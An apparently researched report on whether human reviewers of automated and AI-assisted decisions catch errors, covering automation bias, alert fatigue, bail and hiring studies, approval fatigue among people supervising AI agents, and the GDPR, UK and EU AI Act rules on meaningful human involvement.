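| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 88 | 7 | 35 |
| Errors missed | 12 | 3 | 15 |

With the same number of cases, the better system leaves fewer errors overall, even though its reviewers are less alert. The danger comes when the organisation uses it to process far more cases. Managers see only the errors that reviewers catch, so they would see that number fall from 88 to 35 while the number of people harmed by missed errors rose from 12 to 15.

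### Alert fatigue

Reviewers can also get used to a system being wrong. Prescribing software usually applies fixed rules to a patient's record and warns the doctor about a recorded allergy, a risky combination of drugs or an unusual dose. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates from many studies that clinicians dismiss 79.8% of warnings about drug combinations. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they start dismissing warnings without much thought.

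But many of the dismissals are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug warnings. In one intensive care study, clinicians dismissed 93% of the dose warnings, and the researchers judged 88.8% of those dismissals appropriate. At those rates, clinicians would correctly dismiss about 826 of every 1,000 warnings, wrongly dismiss 104 and accept 70.

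When clinicians dismissed an allergy alert, they often explained that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For example, a record may still list a penicillin allergy years after the patient took penicillin without a reaction. These cases are context-sensitive because the rule checks the allergy field but not the later treatment. A high dismissal rate may therefore be the fault of the rule rather than the doctor.

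Clinicians' dismissals of allergy warnings were justified most often, with researchers judging between 63.4% and 100% of them appropriate. For warnings about drug combinations, the range was 0% to 95%. This wide range probably reflects differences in the hospitals, the warnings and the researchers' standards as well as in the clinicians. One of the most common reasons clinicians gave for dismissing a warning was "will monitor", which could mean that they had a considered plan or that they chose the quickest option on the menu.

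Researchers have therefore firmly established that clinicians dismiss most warnings, but not how much fatigue contributes. To show fatigue, they would have to find that clinicians heed fewer valid warnings as the number of useless ones grows. O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent way of measuring alert fatigue, and only five of their 44 studies examined patient outcomes.

Automation bias and alert fatigue may share a cause, even though they look like opposites. People learn to accept a system's flags when nearly all of them are right, and to dismiss them when nearly all are wrong. Either habit saves time and gives the right answer in most cases, but it also makes people miss the exceptions.

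### Loss of skill

Reviewers who no longer do the work themselves may also forget how to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice during normal operation but has to step in when something unusual has happened and the work is hardest.

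Suppose a benefits officer used to calculate earnings from payslips but now approves figures from the software. After five years, the officer may no longer be able to spot a wrong calculation, and new recruits may never have learned how.

The most direct recent evidence comes from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

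The doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so the fall is striking. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from those before it. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is a short time to lose such a well-practised skill, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the highlight, which could be easier to reverse. This single study needs repeating before anyone treats the six-point drop as a normal effect of using AI.

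### High agreement in the field

Outside experiments, researchers rarely know which decisions were wrong, so they often report how frequently staff agree with the system. From 2014, Polish job centres asked unemployed people a series of questions, and software used the answers to assign each person one of three profiles, which determined the help they were offered. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, staff changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found fault with the legal basis.

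Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire and the software calculates a risk level. The Éticas Foundation, which audited the system from outside in 2022, reported that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases.

High agreement rates can result from careful reviewers checking a good system, though critics often quote them as evidence of rubber-stamping. Suppose a system gets 950 out of 1,000 cases right. A perfect reviewer changes the 50 wrong results and agrees with the system 95% of the time. A reviewer who changes 50 results at random also agrees 95% of the time, but on average corrects two or three errors and introduces 47 or 48 new ones.

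Agreement is more informative when we can also estimate how often the system is wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of results they change, so their catch rate can't exceed the share of results they change divided by the share that are wrong. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, staff caught at most 5.8% of the errors. If 0.5% were wrong, they could have caught every error. An error rate that low would be surprising for a short questionnaire that sorted people into three groups, so the Polish figure suggests weak review. But it doesn't show whether staff missed the errors or noticed them and let them stand. Panoptykon reported that lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors discouraged staff from changing results.

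The way a system records disagreement also affects the figure. VioGén lets officers raise the calculated risk but not lower it, so an officer who thinks it is too high counts as agreeing. If staff change an answer on the form until the result looks right, the system records no disagreement. Australia's home care assessors now have an incentive to do this.

Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial is much stronger evidence of careless review than any agreement rate, because that is too little time to review a claim, however good the software is.

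### Recommendations that discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers notice unfairness when a system's results are otherwise plausible. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some participants received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

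The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those with the fair system made choices less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to reject a recommendation.

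Even attentive reviewers can miss errors. A recommendation to hire one qualified man over one qualified woman can look reasonable on its own, and the discrimination may become visible only across hundreds of recommendations.

This project provides stronger evidence than a small student experiment because it had more participants and they had professional experience. But it is only one project, its decisions were simulated, and professionals might act differently if they had to meet the rejected applicant or answer a discrimination claim.

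### Approving the actions of AI agents

The same problems are now appearing among people who supervise AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps such as editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent can also produce plans, messages and changes faster than anyone can read them.

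Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers, to cope, treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Checking a plan is quicker than checking every action, but it misses any action that departs from the plan. Their position paper makes a good case that approval fatigue is likely, but it reports no new experiment and does not measure how many harmful actions people approve because of that fatigue.

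Figures on actual use are harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, rather than becoming complacent. That may be a better use of their attention, since they no longer have to approve hundreds of harmless actions. The figures do not measure whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

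## When does human review make decisions worse?

A reviewer who misses an error leaves the decision no worse than it would have been without review. But reviewers can also change right decisions to wrong ones, and if they do this more often than they correct wrong ones, the agency would make fewer mistakes without them. Psychologists were arguing about this problem long before benefit agencies used software.

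### Too many broken legs

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what someone will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Either an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement, or a clerk puts them into a formula and accepts the result. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in every one the formula did at least as well. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl counts 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the expert. Many of the others were close to ties, but a tie is still a reason to use the formula, because it costs much less.

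Some psychologists rejected the comparison. Gordon Allport had argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his future depends on his own circumstances. Meehl answered that nobody knows all of those circumstances, and that a person who decides many such cases will make fewer mistakes by relying on the frequency.

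Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. His example was a person whom a formula expects to go to the cinema but who has a broken leg. Such injuries are too rare for the formula to include, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction. The example is persuasive because anyone can check the fracture, and it will almost certainly stop the person from going. A reviewer's reasons are often weaker. "She sounded evasive on the phone" may seem just as decisive to the official who heard her, but it is hard to check and may predict very little.

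Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl discuss this problem in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science*. In one study they describe, researchers asked clinicians to identify patients with progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results.

| Correct identifications | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown the formula's result | Formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 63% | 68% | 83% |
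| More experienced | 58% | 75% | 83% |

The formula helped both groups, but both would have done better by following it every time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They thought experts might outperform formulas if they overruled them less often, but said nobody had tested this properly.

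### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, looked for the same pattern in 15 firms recruiting for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of new hires left within about 99 days. The firms adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

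After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer, even though managers often overruled it. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. Managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points), the people they hired stayed 6–7% less time.

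The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had passed them over. This could explain the pattern, but the pattern persisted when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. The researchers also looked at applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Output figures, available for about a quarter of hires, gave no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

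Managers who made many exceptions did worse in this study than those who made few, but not every exception was necessarily a mistake, and a ban would have stopped the good ones too. Hoffman and colleagues also warn against applying the finding to skilled jobs, where an interview may reveal more. The managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Many reviewers of automated decisions have the same problem because they rarely find out what happened to the claimant.

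### Judges who overruled a points score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests human review of bail decisions more directly, because it estimates what would have happened if the formula had decided alone. It covers 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The formula gave defendants points for facts such as previous convictions and age at first arrest, converted the totals into scores from 1 to 6, and recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for the risk of a new crime. Many benefit agencies use this kind of points formula, although the designers of this one chose the facts by analysing past cases.

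The 62 judges could overrule the recommendation for any reason. By law, their only aim was to release most defendants while limiting "misconduct", which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, the researchers compared those 83 with the 83 whom the formula rated least risky. If more of the judge's 83 committed misconduct, the judge had picked out the risky defendants less well than the formula would have. Comparing equal numbers keeps a judge from looking worse merely for being more lenient. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers estimated this from the results of more lenient judges who had received similar cases.

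Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. On average, their choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the formula at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the formula, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the formula. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them by counting overrides. They seem to have made better use of facts that the formula left out. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after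 hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges had no more years of experience, but they were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This minority of reviewers is the best evidence against the claim that people can't improve on formulas, because they do find important facts that the formula misses. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other reviewers which of these facts matter, such as whether a defendant can afford bail, but they did not test such training. They also cite mixed evidence from medicine on whether departures from guidelines are justified. In one study, most of doctors' departures from a guideline on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives, as patients, followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did,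 perhaps because they knew more.

The judges also had little chance to find anything the formula had missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. Allegheny's call workers, by contrast, had heard the caller. The bail study is strong evidence against letting people second-guess a formula from the same file, but it is less relevant to an official who phones the payroll office for new information.

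### People combined with AI

Laboratory experiments cover a wider range of tasks, though most involve learned models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues summarise, pools 370 results from 106 experiments. It expresses each result as g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

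People using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second figure hides the split between losses where the AI was the stronger of the two (g = −0.54) and gains where the people were (g = 0.46). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same screen layout and similar participants:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
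|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the hotel review results, where participants were barely better than chance and sometimes rejected good advice.

As a model improves, people may get better results with it even while falling further short of what it could do alone. The split therefore does not support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes. In the experiments where the AI was stronger, people gained more from using it than the overall average (g = 0.74).

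In an update covering newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search for studies and extract the figures, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments might explain it. The update excludes rule-based decision aids, so it applies to a benefit rule only by analogy.

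The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made different mistakes. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, however, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Seeing that output first may make it hard to offer a separate answer.

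### When corrections outnumber new mistakes

A short formula shows how much depends on the quality of the system. Suppose it gets a share e of its decisions wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of the wrong decisions, known as the catch rate. They also change a share f of the right decisions to wrong ones, known as the wrongful change rate. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is then:

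e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part counts errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts errors that they add. Naito's formula for missed errors includes only the first part, so under that formula review can never make decisions worse. Subtracting the original error rate, e, from the full formula leaves f(1 − e) − de. Review therefore reduces errors only when de is greater than f(1 − e).

Suppose reviewers check 100,000 decisions, catch 60% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the right results.

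| | System wrong 0.5% of the time | System wrong 2% of the time | System wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Errors corrected | 300 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| New errors added | 995 | 980 | 600 |
| Errors after review | 1,195 | 1,780 | 16,600 |
| Share of changes that were right | 23% | 55% | 98% |

The same reviewers more than double the errors of the best system and remove well over half of the errors of the worst. Their review leaves the number of errors unchanged when the system's error rate is f ÷ (d + f), or about 1.6%. Equivalently, review reduces errors when more than half of the reviewers' changes are right (last row). Dawes, Faust and Meehl believed experts usually did not meet this condition.

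A small rise in the wrongful change rate adds many errors because it applies to every decision the system got right. If the rate were 5% instead of 1%, errors in the middle column would rise from 2,000 to 5,700. The reviewers in the earlier earnings match example had that 5% rate, but they did more good than harm because they saw only flagged claims, a quarter of which were wrong. Selective review is therefore a good answer to this objection if the agency can identify a group of cases with a high error rate.

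The table also assumes that reviewers behave the same way however rare errors are, but they may be less likely to change any result when errors are rare. If they catch only 40% of the best system's errors and wrongly change 0.1% of its right results, errors fall from 500 to about 400. A low error rate therefore does not prove that review is harmful. To find out whether it is, an agency has to measure both how often reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly change right results.

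Review also takes time. At ten minutes a case, checking 100,000 decisions takes about 16,700 hours. With the system that is wrong 2% of the time, review prevents 220 errors overall, or one for about every 76 hours of work. The agency might prevent more by using those hours to find out why the rule fails. If it rushes the reviews instead, they may get worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners which found that promotions that reduced their time for each application led them to search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they granted were less valid on average.

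### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If each system error does harm A and each wrongful change does harm B, review reduces total harm when A × d × e is greater than B × f × (1 − e).

The next table keeps the 60% catch rate and 1% wrongful change rate. It assumes that wrongly paying an ineligible person does one unit of harm and wrongly withholding money from an eligible person does four.

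| | Reviewing proposed suspensions, 0.5% wrong | Reviewing proposed payments, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system's error | Stops an eligible person's money | Pays an ineligible person |
| The reviewer's new error | Pays an ineligible person | Stops an eligible person's money |
| Harm before review | 500 × 4 = 2,000 | 2,000 × 1 = 2,000 |
| Harm after review | 200 × 4 + 995 × 1 = 1,795 | 800 × 1 + 980 × 4 = 4,720 |

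Accounting for harm reverses both conclusions from the simple count. Reviewing the suspensions increases errors but reduces harm, while reviewing the payments reduces errors but more than doubles the harm. This supports checking adverse decisions before favourable ones. It also supports letting some reviewers cancel a suspension but not impose one, since their mistakes will then mostly be the less harmful kind.

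People will disagree about the weights. A minister worried about fraud might count the two errors equally, and a claimant facing eviction might think four is far too low. An agency that sets up a review without choosing weights still favours one error over the other, but nobody has to defend the choice.

### Cover for a bad system

In the first table, review prevents most errors when the system is wrong 40% of the time. No agency should use a system with that error rate, but one that did could truthfully report that its staff had corrected 24,000 decisions, even though another 16,600 people would still have received wrong ones.

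Green objects to this kind of reassurance because ineffective reviewers give a system undeserved legitimacy. Officials and suppliers can point to the reviewer when somebody asks whether the agency should use the tool at all. The harm would not show up in the error formula, because it comes from keeping a system the agency might otherwise have dropped.

Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The agency would have to publish the justification, and it could not use the algorithm until the proposal had passed a democratic review. If an algorithm is unreliable or violates basic rights, adding a human reviewer would not be enough to justify using it. Green does not want to ban governments from using algorithms, or to leave decisions to algorithms alone.

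The argument is convincing about policies that require a reviewer but don't require evidence. It is less clear how often such policies keep bad tools in use. Green's survey covers what policies prescribe, so it can't show how many agencies would have abandoned a tool if they couldn't promise oversight. Some might have run it without reviewers, as Michigan did for many of its fraud findings.

Wilson and colleagues call misleading promises of human review "humanwashing". They point out that organisations can have a legal motive for it, because some European data protection rights apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. To test for it, they propose asking what effect the reviewer has on decisions and what evidence there is for that effect. A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors and wrongly changes no decisions, so the error rate stays the same. The paper is conceptual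 and does not measure how common humanwashing is, but its test is fair, and a well-run review should be able to pass it.

### Who takes the blame

An organisation may also keep a reviewer so that there is someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure can take the blame despite having had little control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

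One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and its other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish argues that this explanation left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring faults.

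The accident is also an example of a wrongful change, since the operators overruled a correct automatic response. The operators made the mistake, but the wrong information on the plant's displays had made it likely. Similarly, if a benefits officer cancels a valid debt because half the file is missing from the screen, disciplining the officer will not prevent the next mistake.

The blame is sometimes partly fair. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures, including its supervision of drivers. Elish's argument still applies when the person is partly at fault, as long as they take more of the blame than their control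 over the system justifies.

Algorithms can also protect the people who use them from blame. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received bail recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. This fits the idea that judges feared blame less when they could point to the recommendation. If so, reviewers who disagree with a recommendation will be more exposed to blame, whatever the facts of the case.

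More public scrutiny may not improve reviewers' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon after. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves, since misconduct by defendants hardly changed and the decisions became no more accurate.

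### Being heard

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Green accepts that some decisions raise ethical questions that call for human judgement about the individual, and cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. He also notes that automated decisions can leave people without proper notice or a real chance to challenge the outcome. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain their circumstances to an official who can respond, even if the official is no more accurate than the formula.

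That is a good reason to have someone talk to the claimant, but a much weaker reason to have a reviewer who never does. The bail judges usually decided before the defendant had spoken. An agency that defends review on these grounds also has to accept the extra wrong decisions it produces, which number 695 with the best system in the first table. The people who receive those decisions may not feel that the process has respected them.

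An agency can reduce that harm by having officials talk to claimants without giving them the power to overrule the result. An official could call every claimant before an adverse decision, listen to the explanation, correct the record and run the rule again. This would have helped a claimant whose wages the system had matched to the wrong person, but not Dana, whose record was accurate. To help her, the official would also have needed the power to set the result aside.

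## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

The most influential legal rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping someone's housing benefit easily meets that condition. Article 22 can apply even to simple software, such as a fixed earnings rule like the one in Dana's case.

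An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. A benefit agency would normally rely on legal authorisation. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. In these cases the law guarantees a reviewer only after the decision, when Dana's money may already have stopped.

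Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines agreed in 2018, European data protection regulators said that an organisation can't avoid the article by inventing human involvement. For the review to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

### A score that decides the loan

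Sometimes one company's software produces a score and another company's employee makes the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

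The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the CJEU had ruled that SCHUFA made no decision, nobody would have owed OQ a proper explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never objects.

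The court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong, and a high rate of agreement with the score would not settle the question. The court was also worried about a gap that opens when three parties are involved, so it is less clear that its reasoning covers a benefit agency whose officials approve flags from the agency's own software.

### Uber's risk team in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what a company has to prove when it says that people reviewed a decision. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that this work was much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and there were no examples of cases in which a conversation with a driver had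 decided whether an account stayed closed. The summary's final paragraph contradicts this by describing the human involvement as meaningful, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency, confirms that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" argument.

The case shows how much the burden of proof matters. Only Uber knew what its reviewers had looked at and for how long, so the drivers could hardly have proved that the review was only a formality.

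The drivers won access to information but did not get their accounts back. Metikoš (2023) notes in the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted drivers' requests for information in three cases that day against Uber and a rival, Ola. The drivers' union, ADCU, which backed the litigation, describes what followed in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had to disclose which factors it considered and roughly how much each one counted. A lower court later found that Uber had not done so for two drivers and imposed the penalty.

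In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine to date. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the fine concerned decisions to block drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also penalised Uber for not telling drivers that the decisions were automated, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026).

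Uber is appealing the fine, which it calls disproportionate. It says people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge them. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber says 126 drivers lost their accounts over ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers blocked on suspicion of fraud, who also lost income.

The fine shows that having no reviewer at all can be very expensive. It offers little guidance on how much a reviewer has to do, because the authority found that there wasn't one. The 2023 ruling is more useful for that, even though far less money was at stake.

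### Britain replaces the ban with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026) brought the new Articles 22A to 22D into force on 5 February 2026. The chapter that contains them, *Rights of the data subject*, defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement".

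Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions if they provide the four safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An agency could therefore automate Dana's earnings check more freely than a decision about sickness benefit, which it could usually automate only with both legal authority and a substantial public interest.

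The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what counts as meaningful human review in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). A reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the result, and have the discretion and authority to change it. Every decision has to be reviewed before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

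The reviewer who handles a later challenge needs much the same powers. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO adds that this person should see all the original data and consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation has a month to respond, or three if the request is complex. Dana could be without her benefit that whole time, because Article 22C does not require the agency to keep paying.

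The ICO suggests that software that only applies a rule set by a person may not be making a decision. Its example is a shop that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* takes this to mean that such systems fall outside the rules. But a person also set the rule that flagged Dana's claim. If the same reasoning applied to her, she would have none of the four safeguards, even though nobody had looked at her case.

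That would be a strange result, and the guidance also contains reasons to reject it. The ICO counts an automatic benefit assessment as solely automated, although its example involves profiling, in which software evaluates someone's personal characteristics. It also says that designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its later decisions. Article 22A itself has no exception for simple rules. The guidance is a consultation draft from March 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's work on the subject as forthcoming. Article 22D also lets ministers settle such questions by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify which cases do or don't have meaningful human involvement.

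Many organisations may not realise that the rules apply to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The sample is small, and these employers may have been unusually willing to talk to a regulator.

If the involvement is meaningful, the Article 22C safeguards no longer apply. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that people can still rely on an older duty. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, about a minister who overruled a council's plans for its schools, the House of Lords held that a public decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information the decision requires. Huq would extend this to information about the software. Before signing Dana's suspension, for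 example, an official might need to know how often the match wrongly counts a late payday as extra income.

This is an argument about how courts should apply the duty, and the duty itself is fairly weak. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had made enough inquiries. The duty also applies only to public bodies, so it would not help someone whose employer or insurer relied on a score.

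### What the AI Act asks of designers and employers

The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems whether or not a person signs the decision. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people for credit, and hiring or dismissing workers. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, list human oversight among seven sets of technical requirements, which also include data quality and record-keeping.

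Under Article 14, a system's provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, but it requires only that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. That requirement is modest, since warnings and training had limited effect in the experiments described earlier.

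Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human review to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for each case, so a regulator would have to treat Cigna's 1.2 seconds as a breach of one of the more general duties.

Reviewers may also lack information because of how the system was built. Punzi and colleagues point out that a recruitment company building on another firm's general-purpose model may not be able to find out enough about that model. The employer who buys the company's finished tool may then struggle to oversee it properly.

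A simple rule may not count as AI under the Act. The legal definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output, and the Act's introductory text excludes systems that use only rules defined by people to carry out operations automatically. Dana's earnings rule and the kind of averaging used in Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act. However, European Commission guidelines from 2025 accept that some systems that reason from knowledge supplied by experts can count as AI, so a system with hand-written rules may still qualify. A points formula is harder to classify if its designers estimated the weights from past cases.

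The EU's most detailed description of a reviewer's job may therefore not apply to the kind of system that caused Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply, because it does not depend on whether the system counts as AI.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and employment. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties would apply from August 2028.

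### California and Canada widen the trigger

California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal at work, covers decisions based primarily on an automated system as well as those based solely on one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) summarises law firms' readings of the law, under which employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

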